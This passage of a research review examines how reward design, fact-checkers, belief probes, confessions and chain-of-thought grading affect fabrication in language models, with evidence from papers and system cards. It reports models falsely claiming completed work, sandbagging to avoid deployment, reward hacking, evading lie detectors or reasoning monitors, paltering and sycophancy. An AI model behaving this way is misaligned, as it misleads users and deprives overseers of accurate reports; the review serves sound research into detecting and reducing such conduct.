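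The ten-claim example helps explain this. Suppose each claim covers one required point, and the judge counts a point as covered whether the claim is true or false. Under 0.5G + 0.5C, an answer with one safe claim scores 0.53 on average, one with all eight safe claims scores 0.75, and one with all ten claims scores 0.55. The checklist term, C, rewards including the safe claims, while the strict term, G, makes adding the doubtful ones lower the average score. Multiplying G by C would not work as well, because a single unsupported sentence would then cancel all credit for coverage.

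Wang and colleagues (2026) conclude that strict rewards make answers better supported but reduce coverage. Their results for Qwen3 4B match this on FACTS Grounding but not on LongFact, where the strict reward nearly doubled the share of wholly supported answers and left coverage about the same. For their other model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, coverage fell on both tests, from 62% to 42% and from 22% to 13%. In early runs with that model, answers became much shorter within a few training steps, so the team had to add a penalty for very short ones.

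The paper's overall averages make Qwen3 4B's loss of coverage look larger because they include a test of writing biographies from memory. On that test, coverage falls from 39% before training to 4–5% after it with every reward, including the one based only on coverage. The rewards don't easily explain this drop, so the researchers may have tested the starting model under different conditions.

Strict rewards had side effects beyond factual questions. Before training, an AI judge preferred the Qwen model's creative writing to that of a fixed comparison model 20.8% of the time. This fell to 10.8% after training with the strict reward, but rose to 29.2% when the three-part checklist reward was used instead. A model that learns to avoid unsupported statements may become cautious even when writing a story that requires invention.

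### Who checked the results

When the same fact-checker supplies the reward and scores the outcome, its mistakes can go unnoticed. If it accepts some kind of false claim, the policy can learn to make more of them, and the final score will count them as true. The table shows how far each study separated the fact-checking used for the reward from that used for the final score.

| Study | Checker used in training | Checker used for the results | Human check |
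|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Kulikov and colleagues | VeriScore, run with Llama 3.3 70B | VeriScore, run with its original models | None |
| Chen, Asai and colleagues | Qwen3 32B, looking for contradictions | GPT-4.1 models, looking for support | None reported |
| Wang and colleagues (2025) | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-OSS-120B for FACTS Grounding, Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search for the other long answers | Researchers counted refusals |
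| Luo and colleagues | VeriScore | VeriScore, run with GPT-5 | None reported |
| Wang and colleagues (2026) | AI judge with instructions for labelling sentences | Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-OSS-120B, with the same instructions | None reported |

Using a different model for the final score catches mistakes peculiar to one model but misses those built into the procedure. Both versions of VeriScore search Google for evidence, so both could accept a false claim that appears on many web pages.

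Chen, Asai and colleagues changed the most between training and testing, which matters because their verifier approves any statement that its documents do not contradict. Web pages rarely include a statement that a particular book or article does not exist, so an invented reference would usually pass. The documents also came from a search based on an earlier model's response to the prompt, and might not cover a new claim. In the final tests, a claim needed positive support to count as correct, and the share of unsupported claims still fell sharply. The policy therefore did not exploit the verifier's leniency on a large scale, at least in biographies and descriptions of real things. Neither test specifically measured invented references.

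The results of Wang and colleagues (2025) also suggest that the policies learned more than how to score well with one judge. For Qwen3 4B, the share of wholly accurate answers rose from 47.1% to 79.4% on the test scored by the training judge, and from 38.0% to 73.0% on LongFact, which Gemini scored. But judges can differ widely on the same answers. When Wang and colleagues (2026) trained their second model on the checklist alone, Gemini rated 19.3% of its FACTS Grounding answers as wholly supported, while GPT-OSS-120B rated 38.5% as wholly supported.

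Human checkers could settle some of these doubts by checking a sample of the claims the model made before and after training. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues say that human checking would have been too expensive, citing an estimate of $4 per answer. At that price, checking 250 answers each from the starting model and the trained one would cost $2,000.

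## Tests of whether models assert what they internally represent as true

Better fact-checking would show how often a trained model is right, but not why its answers changed. Suppose a model invents birthdays in biographies but stops after training. It may have learned the real dates. It may have learned to leave out details it hasn't stored, including these dates. Or it may have learned that the evaluator looks up birthdays, and now invents childhood hobbies, which the evaluator can't check. The count of false birthdays would fall by the same amount in all three cases.

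Researchers could tell these cases apart if they could estimate what the model internally represents as true, which they often call its belief. The table shows what they would expect to find.

| What training did | Estimated beliefs | Match between beliefs and assertions | Errors the evaluator would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added knowledge | More accurate | About the same | Fewer |
| Improved the model's reports | About the same | Closer | Fewer |
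| Taught it to avoid what the evaluator catches | About the same | Closer only on claims the evaluator can check | As many as before, or more |

A single training run can have more than one of these effects. When Chen, Asai and colleagues made their trained model answer every short question, it was only as accurate as before training, so new knowledge can't explain its lower error rate. On biographies, where a checker may miss some claims, better reports and avoidance are both still possible explanations.

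Higher accuracy doesn't prove that a model has learned new facts either. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) separate facts a model never stored from facts it stored but fails to recall. They report that leading models store nearly all the facts in the test but often fail to recall them, and that reasoning before answering lets them recall a substantial share of the facts they otherwise miss. A reward could therefore raise accuracy just by improving recall.

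### Ways of estimating belief

The simplest method is to ask the model whether a statement is true and read off the probability it gives to "Yes" as the first word of its reply. But this probability measures how the model answers, which training can change without changing what the model represents. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested models on statements containing a negation, such as "Paris is not in Italy". A probe of the models' internal activity could separate true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model. Several pretrained models did not use this information in their answers, and later training corrected this. On another set of texts, however, later training made the answers less accurate at telling the categories apart. Pretrained models also adjusted their answers too little for a stated base rate, while most models with later training adjusted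 them too much.

Researchers can also ask a model the same question many times. Inconsistent answers suggest that it is guessing, but consistent answers are harder to interpret. The MIT Jameel Clinic, a centre for AI and health, points out that this method measures a model's self-confidence, and that a model can be confidently wrong. A model might repeat a falsehood because it represents the falsehood as true or because training taught it to say so. The policies that Hofstätter and colleagues trained to call apples square might well have passed a consistency test.

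Asking about the same thing in different ways is a harder test. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave a range of models 16 different requests about each of 500 cases, in each of three settings. In the medical setting, a model read a patient's details and then had to state the probability of chronic kidney disease, decide whether to order a test, or accept or refuse a bet. Smolin and Wilder assumed that a single number z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 responses. They estimated z from some responses and used it to predict the others. For a yes-or-no decision, the formula was

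log-odds of "yes" = α + β · (log-odds of z)

where α captures how readily the model says yes to that request and β how closely its decision follows z. For highly capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order about 80–95% of the time. Weaker models were much less predictable. Stated probabilities were relatively good measures of z, especially in the strongest models.

These results suggest that a capable model's responses fit together well enough for "belief" to be a useful description. But all 16 responses are outputs, so if training had taught a model to overstate a risk in every format, the estimate of z would be too high as well. The estimate also depends on when researchers ask, because z changed as the models reasoned.

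A probe relies less on the model's output. To build one, researchers give the model statements they know to be true or false and record its activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing the text. They then train the probe to predict from those numbers whether a statement is true. If it works on new statements, the activations contain information about truth, though the model may not use that information when it writes. The probe may also have learned to detect something that accompanies truth in its training examples, such as familiar wording. A failed probe, like the one Wen and colleagues tried, doesn't show that the information is missing.

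Further training can make an old probe unreliable. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) reviews several studies of this problem. In one, GRPO changed the activation pattern a probe had to read, but a probe retrained on the new model was as accurate as before. In another, a retrained probe for one kind of programming task could still separate cheating code from honest code, while probes for deception in general did much worse. In a third, imitation training damaged a model's ability to say "I don't know", even though probes could still separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones, which fits Schulman's argument about imitation.

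Some kinds of training change the probe's readings too. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had models play characters with outdated beliefs, such as Aristotle, who would deny that the Earth orbits the Sun. Instructions and ordinary fine-tuning changed what the models said but had little effect on truth probes' readings. Training a model's character more thoroughly shifted the readings somewhat. The largest shift came from emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour changes a model's conduct much more widely. Whether a false statement is a lie or an honest error may therefore depend on how the model was trained.

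### An index of indifference to truth

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, measured how RLHF affects the match between belief and assertion. They take their term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" for speech produced without regard for truth. Their Bullshit Index is

BI = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between the probability the model gives to a statement being true and whether it claims that the statement is true (1) or false (0). The index is near 0 when claims follow beliefs closely and near 1 when the two are unrelated. A model that always claimed the opposite of its beliefs would also score near 0, so the researchers check whether r is negative.

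In Liang and colleagues' main experiment, the model acts as a shopping assistant. It has information about three products, while the customer sees only the prices and asks for a particular feature. They varied the assistant's information about whether the cheapest product had that feature, creating 3,600 scenarios. They compared two small Llama models before and after RLHF aimed at immediate user satisfaction, and an AI judge classified the claims. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B claimed that the cheapest product had the feature.

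| Information given to the assistant | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Llama 2 7B changed in much the same way. In one example, a customer wanted a microwave oven with a quick-start button, but the information about the cheapest oven didn't mention one. Before RLHF, the assistant told the customer that the button wasn't clearly specified. Afterwards, it claimed all three ovens had the button and recommended the cheapest.

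This part of the evidence doesn't depend on an estimate of what the model believed, because the relevant information was in the prompt. When the prompt included the fact that a product lacked the feature, the model almost certainly knew it, so RLHF made its reports worse.

The index also rose, by 0.285. To estimate belief, the researchers asked the model whether the product had the feature, with "1" for yes and "2" for no, and used the probabilities it gave the two answers. They conclude that RLHF left the model's beliefs largely intact but weakened their influence on its claims.

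That conclusion is less certain than the figures in the table. The question about belief had no option for missing information, so a model that lacked the information still had to divide its probability between yes and no. RLHF may also have changed how the model answers such questions. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that token probabilities may not fully capture a model's uncertainty.

A rise in the index doesn't necessarily mean indifference either. Suppose a model's beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and it claims that a statement is true whenever it gives it a probability above 50%. Its index is 0.13. If training lowers this threshold to 5%, the index rises to 0.62, although beliefs still determine every claim. The theory of reward thresholds predicts such a change when an evaluator approves many confident errors. Customers would hear more falsehoods whether the model had become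 indifferent or only lowered its threshold, but a model that still uses its beliefs might need only a different reward to become reliable again.

Liang and colleagues also report indices of 0.95 for GPT-4o mini and 0.99 for GPT-4o on a broader test, without comparing versions before and after RLHF. These scores are even harder to interpret. Every scenario stated something unfavourable about a product or service, such as an investment fund's high risk, and the test measured whether the model disclosed it. Since the prompt supplied the fact each time, the model's belief in it should have been high throughout. A correlation needs variation, so it could be close to zero however the model decided what to disclose. (The paper's table also gives a correlation of −0.48 for GPT-4o mini, which would make its index 0.52. A misplaced decimal point is the likely reason.)

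RLHF also increased *paltering*, or misleading people with literally true statements. For example, an assistant might praise a fund's past returns and leave out its risks. Liang and colleagues estimated that the harm paltering did to customers' choices nearly doubled after RLHF and exceeded the harm from unverified claims. Checking claims one at a time, whether against the facts or against the model's beliefs, would miss most paltering.

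### Using an internal signal as the reward

If a probe can detect false claims, developers can train a model on the probe's output. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, did this with Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google:

1. Gemma wrote long factual answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model, picked out the claims and checked them with web searches.
2. The researchers trained one probe to locate claims from Gemma's activations and another to predict which ones Gemini would label false.
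3. When the second probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to maintain, retract or correct it.
4. Two more probes estimated whether the retraction or correction had dealt with the error. The reward was this estimate multiplied by ratings for legibility and relevance.

Prasad and colleagues report 58% fewer hallucinations, but most of this reduction did not come from a change in what the model first wrote. They divide it into three parts:

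- **10 points** came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place.
- **35 points** came from inserting corrections while the model was still writing, which made the rest of the answer more accurate.
- **13 points** came from the corrections themselves.

For the full figure, the system also made 32 attempts at each correction and used the probes to choose one. The original Gemma, with the probes and inserted corrections but no reinforcement learning, achieved a reduction of about 31%. The figure most comparable with other training experiments is therefore 10%. Even with the full system, the probes caught only 56% of the trained model's hallucinations, and 42% of those they caught remained unresolved.

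The probes learned to predict Gemini's verdicts, so they may also have learned Gemini's mistakes. Prasad and colleagues describe them as reading the model's beliefs, but the probes' output is better understood as a prediction of what a fact-checker would decide. Using the probes for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for using Gemini.

One comparison suggests that Gemma's activations held information missing from its answers. The researchers generated 256 possible corrections for each error and chose among them using either the probes or Gemma's own written ratings. The corrections chosen using the probes succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often. Some of this gap probably arose because the probes were trained on Gemini's labels, while Gemma wasn't trained to rate corrections.

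A policy might also learn to satisfy the probes without becoming more accurate. As a precaution, Prasad and colleagues kept an unchanged copy of the original Gemma, had it read the policy's text, and calculated the reward from the copy's activations. They then looked for signs that the reward had stopped measuring what they wanted:

- Choosing corrections with the trained model's activations worked about as well as choosing them with the original's, though they tested this on only one training run.
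- The trained model made 63.4 claims per answer, against 63.6 before training, so it hadn't simply written less.
- Gemini preferred the trained model's answers in 50.9% of 1,000 comparisons.
- Scores on ten standard tests barely changed, apart from a fall of two points on MMLU.

These checks make a large failure unlikely, but they are not fully independent. Gemini produced both the labels for the probes and the final scores using the same instructions, so a false claim that it marks as true could pass both times. The researchers checked samples by hand and warn that longer training might weaken the safeguard. One study that *Honesty Is a Race* reviews supports a similar precaution. In that study, a probe stayed largely reliable when its score was used as a reward, as long as the training algorithm did not also calculate how to change the model's activations to raise that score.

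*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) implies that rewards based on a lie detector can make a model either more honest or better at evading the detector, so developers need separate evidence of honesty.

### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that answers the user and then writes a confession. The confession lists the instructions that the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A reward model scores the confession only for honesty and completeness. Admitting a fault doesn't reduce the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheated can earn additional reward by admitting it.

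Training a model to confess can work even with an imperfect judge. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider a model that has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem properly and a 50% chance of fooling the tests, so cheating has the higher expected reward. If a false denial in the confession would also fool the judge half the time, confessing has the higher expected reward as long as the judge accepts an honest confession more than half the time. This is plausible because the model can point to the exact place where it cheated.

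OpenAI tested this by having a model write sentences of specified lengths and scoring its answers with a weak judge that was bad at counting words. The model learned to put false word counts after its sentences, and the judge became worse at detecting failures in the main answers. The same judge scored the confessions, yet these became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all its failures.

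OpenAI reports an average false-negative probability of 4.4% on tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. It defines a false negative as a response in which the model broke an instruction and then didn't admit it. As worded, this is a share of all responses, so the share of violations that the model didn't admit would be higher. If the model broke instructions in 20% of its responses, for example, it would have failed to admit 22% of those violations.

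According to OpenAI, almost all the missed faults occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't detect its mistake. This limits what confessions can do about hallucination, because a model that represents a false date as true will repeat the mistake in an honest confession. Confessions should work better when the model has some internal sign that a statement is unsupported, as when it claims to have run a test it never ran.

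Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after a newer training run. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, but when it had behaved badly, it became more likely to state that it had failed an objective. Before the run, it had often said it was unsure. Results worsened after training on a test of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly), in which the model learns that a score above 50% will prevent its deployment. In most of the missed cases, the model admitted submitting wrong answers but not that it did so to stay below the limit.

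The argument for confessions is weaker when the model denies any fault, because a denial, unlike an admission, doesn't point to something the judge can check. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance* argues that checking such a denial is as hard as checking the original answer. The commenter accepts that confessions can expose faults people would have missed, as long as models are bad at predicting which false statements will go undetected. More capable models may be better at predicting this.

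Confessions also come after the answer, so they don't stop a user from reading a fabrication unless the developer acts on them first. Barak and colleagues warn that, because confessions follow a fixed structure, a model might answer honestly about the faults developers ask about and leave out others.

### Keeping graders away from the chain of thought

A model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, sometimes reveals problems that nobody thought to ask about. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes down its intention to cheat, which makes the cheating easier to detect. If a grader penalised the model for writing this down, training might teach it to omit the intention but still cheat.

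OpenAI therefore recommends in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 29 September 2026, that automated graders should not see the chain of thought during reinforcement learning. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, this is meant to prevent models from evading those who monitor their reasoning. However, OpenAI has disclosed that graders accidentally saw the reasoning in some of the training of recent models. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the evidence that this had not made the models harder to monitor.

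The recommendation conflicts with some methods for reducing fabrication. Li and Ng, Ren and colleagues, and Fan and colleagues all reward models for factual statements in their written reasoning. These rewards target false facts rather than admissions of cheating, so they may do less damage. But a model can also earn more reward by leaving a doubtful step out of its written reasoning while still relying on it, and a monitor would then see less of the reasoning it needs to check.

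## Evidence from deployed systems

Companies often report that a new language model makes fewer factual errors than the one it replaces. These reports cover systems that people use, whereas most of the experiments above used small open models. But they are weaker evidence about what reduced the errors, because a new model can differ from the old one in size, pretraining data, search access, reasoning time and feedback training all at once. To credit feedback training with a lower error rate, a developer would have to compare two versions that differ only in that training, but the figures developers publish mostly compare one released product with another.

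Developers report these tests in documents called system cards. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI says its work on Astra's behaviour ranged from the mix of pretraining data to the grading of answers during reinforcement learning. Any of these changes could account for an improvement over the previous model.

Web search can greatly reduce a model's hallucination rate without any change to its training. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 on difficult questions in four subjects. The model's average hallucination rate was 60.0% without web search and 30.2% with it.

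### OpenAI's counts of factual errors

In August 2026, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant, a model for everyday ChatGPT conversations, with GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI's system card for the update, *GPT-5.6* (2026), reports error rates on three sets of prompts. An AI grader with web access looked for mistakes in the answers, and OpenAI calculated the share of claims that were wrong and the share of responses with at least one wrong claim. The table shows how far these rates fell compared with GPT-5.5 Instant.

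| Prompts | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Typical of ChatGPT conversations that rely heavily on facts | about 60% | about 30% |
| From conversations in which users reported a factual error by an earlier model | about 60% | about 30% |
| Difficult medical, legal and financial questions | about 60% | over 60% |

OpenAI deliberately made all three sets difficult and warns that the error rates do not show how often ordinary users encounter mistakes. The second set may also put older models at a disadvantage. If two models are equally accurate but make mistakes on different subjects, one will do better on a test made up of questions the other got wrong. This effect is unlikely to explain most of Sol's improvement, because its error rate fell by about as much on the other two sets.

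The problem is more serious for GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI tested its factual accuracy on conversations that users had flagged. In these conversations, Astra made substantially fewer errors than Sol, especially when it spent little time reasoning, and was less likely to repeat the mistake a user had reported. Earlier models had made those mistakes, so a new model with different weaknesses would repeat fewer of them even if it were no more accurate overall.

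A model can also reduce its errors by writing less. On HealthBench, the test based on health conversations, Sol's answers were 21% shorter on average than GPT-5.5 Instant's. If Sol had left out claims at random, the share of responses with an error would have fallen by at most about 21%, and the share of wrong claims would have stayed the same. Leaving out mainly doubtful claims could reduce both rates much more, as it did in the experiments with fact-checking rewards. OpenAI reports the two error rates for its factual prompts, but not how many correct claims the answers lost or how often the models abstained.

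The results also depend on the grader. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers an earlier release, reports that people independently judged claims extracted by a similar grader and agreed with its verdicts on 75% of them. OpenAI examined the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch real errors that the people had missed. The grader may therefore be more accurate than the people who checked it, but the 75% figure doesn't measure how many false claims the grader accepts.

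A fallible grader can still compare two models fairly if it misses the same share of each model's errors. As in the fact-checking experiments, this is less likely if a similar grader supplied the training reward. OpenAI does not say whether its grader resembles the reward it used to train Sol.

The measured error rate can fall by more than the true rate when the grader misses some false claims. As an invented example, suppose the old model made 20 false claims per 100, and the grader caught 15 of them. With the new model, the grader catches six per 100, so the measured error rate has fallen by 60%. If the grader still misses five, the true rate has fallen from 20% to 11%, or by 45%. If training has increased the number it misses to ten, the true rate has fallen only to 16%, or by 20%.

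OpenAI also ran a comparison in which the grader was less likely to favour the newer model. It asked GPT-5 for long factual answers using prompts from LongFact and FActScore, and used o3, its previous reasoning model, to check each claim on the web. The reasoning version of GPT-5 made less than a fifth as many errors as o3. If o3 tends to overlook its own kinds of mistake, that would have made o3 look better. The gap was similar with and without browsing, so better search can't fully explain it. But we still don't know how much of the improvement came from feedback training, or whether o3 also graded answers during GPT-5's training.

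### Rewarding models for admitting failure

OpenAI gives more detail about how it trained GPT-5 to stop falsely claiming that it had done something, as the older o3 model sometimes did. OpenAI acknowledges that reinforcement learning with fallible graders can teach this behaviour.

To counteract this, OpenAI gave GPT-5 tasks that it could not complete and rewarded it for admitting that. Some coding tasks needed network access or hardware that the model did not have. In other tasks, the browsing tool failed, or the user asked about an image that was missing. OpenAI then compared the reasoning version of GPT-5 with o3 on four tests. The first three rows of the table show how often each model gave a deceptive response. The last row shows how often each model failed to abstain when it should have, calculated from OpenAI's figures for successful abstentions.

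| Test | o3 | GPT-5 | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% | 64% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% | 82% |
| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% | 90% |
| AbstentionBench, a public set of questions that a model should decline to answer | 56% | 47% | 16% |

The first three tests closely resemble the tasks OpenAI used in training. The change was much smaller on AbstentionBench, which other researchers designed. GPT-5 may therefore have learned to admit failure mainly in situations like those in its training. AbstentionBench could also be harder for other reasons. OpenAI does not report results for a version of GPT-5 trained without these rewards.

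Two tests compare GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra at maximum reasoning effort. In the first, OpenAI chose coding tasks likely to provoke dishonesty and counted misleading statements in the final response, such as false reports of completed actions or checks. Sol's rate was four times Astra's. In the second, the models had a task that would normally need a web search, but no search tool was available. Sol was ten times as likely as Astra to omit the missing tool from its final message.

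These gaps bear directly on fabrication, because a model that falsely reports completing a check has invented an event. OpenAI ran both tests without the standard instructions it uses in its products to discourage such behaviour, so the absolute rates are weak evidence of how often it happens in normal use.

It is less clear how far the results apply to other situations. OpenAI built several of Astra's other behaviour tests after training had finished, but does not say so for these two. If Astra's training included broken tools, as GPT-5's did, the tenfold gap may show that Astra learned to report this failure rather than failures in general.

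OpenAI warns that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. This is harder to check in Astra than in Sol, because Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. Astra's final messages were more honest in these tests, but researchers have less evidence about why.

### When accuracy and errors move apart

On SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini was slightly less accurate than o4-mini but made far fewer errors. The GPT-5 system card also shows this contrast, listing the newer model as GPT-5-thinking-mini, and includes results for two larger models. All the models answered without web access. The last two columns are calculated from OpenAI's figures.

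| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% |
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% | 54% |
| GPT-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 58% |

For every 100 questions, GPT-5-thinking-mini gave two fewer right answers and 49 fewer wrong ones than its predecessor, o4-mini. It did not recall more facts, so nearly all of its improvement came from declining to answer.

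The larger model, GPT-5-thinking, changed much less. It answered more than twice as many questions correctly as the mini version, but it also gave more wrong answers because it rarely abstained. Wei and colleagues produced a shift like the mini model's by giving abstention its own reward. OpenAI does not say what led the mini model to abstain, so we cannot conclude from the resemblance that OpenAI used a similar reward.

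Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model released with two levels of safeguards. The card reports that, on factual questions without search, this model abstains less often than Claude Mythos 5 and gives both more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, is slightly lower, but the difference is within the margin of error.

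The net score barely changed, which means the model gave about as many extra wrong answers as extra right ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

Changes in other kinds of honesty were also mixed in this release. The new model was less likely than its predecessors to claim falsely that it had completed a task. But it was more likely than recent Claude models to follow a developer's instruction to state something it could identify as false, if it assessed the potential harm as small.

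*Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, gives a full breakdown of its results on Anthropic's own set of difficult questions. The model got 60.1% right and was unsure about 12.9%, which leaves 27.0% wrong. It was the most accurate of the five models compared (Claude Opus 4.6 got 41% right), yet it gave a wrong answer about twice as often as it expressed uncertainty.

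### An independent ranking

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a test of factual knowledge. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Version 1.1, released in October 2026, leaves out questions that had become too easy, so its scores are not comparable with older ones.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

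wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted)

OpenAI instead defines the hallucination rate for SimpleQA as the share of all questions answered wrongly, which is 40% for GPT-5-thinking. The formula above gives about 89% for the same answers, because out of every 100 questions, the model did not get 45 right, and it gave wrong answers to 40 of those.

The table compares two leading models on 1 November 2026. The figures marked "about" are calculated from the published ones, assuming the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong.

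| Model | Net score | Right | Wrong | Partly right or abstained | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46 | 68% | about 22% | about 10% | about 69% |

Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy in the ranking, and Carbon had the highest net score. Carbon gave about nine fewer right answers per 100 questions than Fable, but about 17 fewer wrong ones. Fable would have scored higher than Carbon if the penalty for each wrong answer had been less than about half a point.

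Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. But it was not among the top three on net score, so it must have answered fewer than half the questions correctly. In an earlier version of Artificial Analysis's ranking, the lowest rate was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that presumably answered few questions correctly and declined nearly all the others.

The rankings have changed since the test began. In the first results (Artificial Analysis, 2025), Anthropic's models led because of their low hallucination rates, while the positions of OpenAI's and xAI's models depended more on accuracy. A year later, an Anthropic model led on accuracy and two Google models had the lowest hallucination rates. A developer's reputation for caution may therefore be a poor guide to how its next model will behave.

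Memorised test questions probably do not explain these results. Artificial Analysis publishes some of its questions and keeps others private, and across 86 models the average scores on the two groups differed by only 0.2 points. But the ranking does not cover how developers trained the models, so it cannot show whether Carbon's restraint came from a reward, imitation or an instruction to abstain when unsure.

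### Invented references and unsupported claims

Short questions also reveal little about invented references, one of the most recognisable kinds of fabrication. HalluHard tests for these directly, using 950 opening questions about law, research, medicine and programming. In each conversation, an AI model playing the user asks two follow-up questions. Except in programming, the tested model has to cite a source for each factual claim, and an AI judge looks for the source and reads its full text where possible.

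A claim fails either because the judge can't find the cited work, which suggests that the model invented it, or because the work exists but doesn't support the claim. In an example from Fan, Delsad and colleagues, a model correctly cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA but said that the benchmark's questions cover time-sensitive knowledge. The paper requires answers that don't change over time.

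The table shows results for questions about research. The third column is the total minus the share of claims with a failed reference, so it counts only claims that cite a real source.

| Model | Reference failed | Real source did not support the claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
| The same, with web search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% |
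| The same, with web search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% |

Search removed most of the failed references for both models, but for GPT-5.2 it barely changed the share of claims whose cited source was real but didn't support them. More than half of the claims still failed, so a user who checked only whether the references existed would wrongly think the problem was nearly solved.

Fan, Delsad and colleagues suggest two reasons. The models could not open PDF files from search results, and many research papers are PDFs, so the models may have described papers they had not read in full. GPT-5.2 also cited more research papers than Claude, which relied more on encyclopedic sources.

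The totals include true claims attached to the wrong source, so they are not shares of false statements. Whether a source supports a claim is also harder to judge. On more than 120 claims from ten answers, the AI judge agreed with two human annotators 97.0% of the time about references, but only 87.9% of the time about support for the claim. The models date from around the end of 2025, and newer ones may do better.

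The human annotators needed about ten hours for these claims because they had to understand the papers first. The crowdworkers in the study by Hosking and colleagues probably spent less than three minutes on each pair of responses. Raters working at that speed could perhaps discover that a paper doesn't exist, but would rarely discover that the cited page doesn't support the claim. A reward based on their approval, or on a program that checks only whether a reference exists, would do little to train a policy to avoid the second kind of error.

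Fan, Delsad and colleagues also asked models short questions about real and invented obscure artworks and papers. The models abstained more often on the invented items and were more likely to hallucinate about the real but little-known ones. This fits the incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues describe, since a model whose training data contained traces of a real paper has some chance of being right.

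In the same test, GPT-5.2 abstained more often with reasoning than without it, while DeepSeek's models abstained less often with reasoning. On the main test, DeepSeek's reasoning and ordinary versions had almost the same hallucination rate (76.8% and 75.8%). These results count against Li and Ng's broad claim that reinforcement learning for reasoning makes models hallucinate more. The effect seems to depend on what else a developer rewards.

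### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the new version was sycophantic, and it named user feedback as one of the causes. This resembles what Williams and colleagues found with simulated users.

User feedback was only one of the causes, so the episode does not show what it would have done by itself. Sycophancy also covers more than false statements, since excessive praise for a business plan may contain no factual error. The case does weaken one doubt about those experiments, because real users' approval can also push a model toward sycophancy.

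OpenAI withdrew the update and changed the system prompt of the version that stayed in use. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI says that system prompts are easy to change but affect a model less than further training does. For GPT-5, it therefore scored responses to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal.

On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's fast version. The improvement also appeared in early trials with real users, where sycophantic responses became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. But OpenAI does not say whether it measured these results with the same scorer it used in training. If it did, both sets of results would leave out any flattery that the scorer overlooked.

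OpenAI continued to use signals from users in GPT-5. A program called a router decides which version of the model should answer each message. OpenAI trains the router on how often users switch models, which responses they prefer, and measured correctness. OpenAI does not say how much weight each of these has, or what happens when users prefer the less accurate answer.
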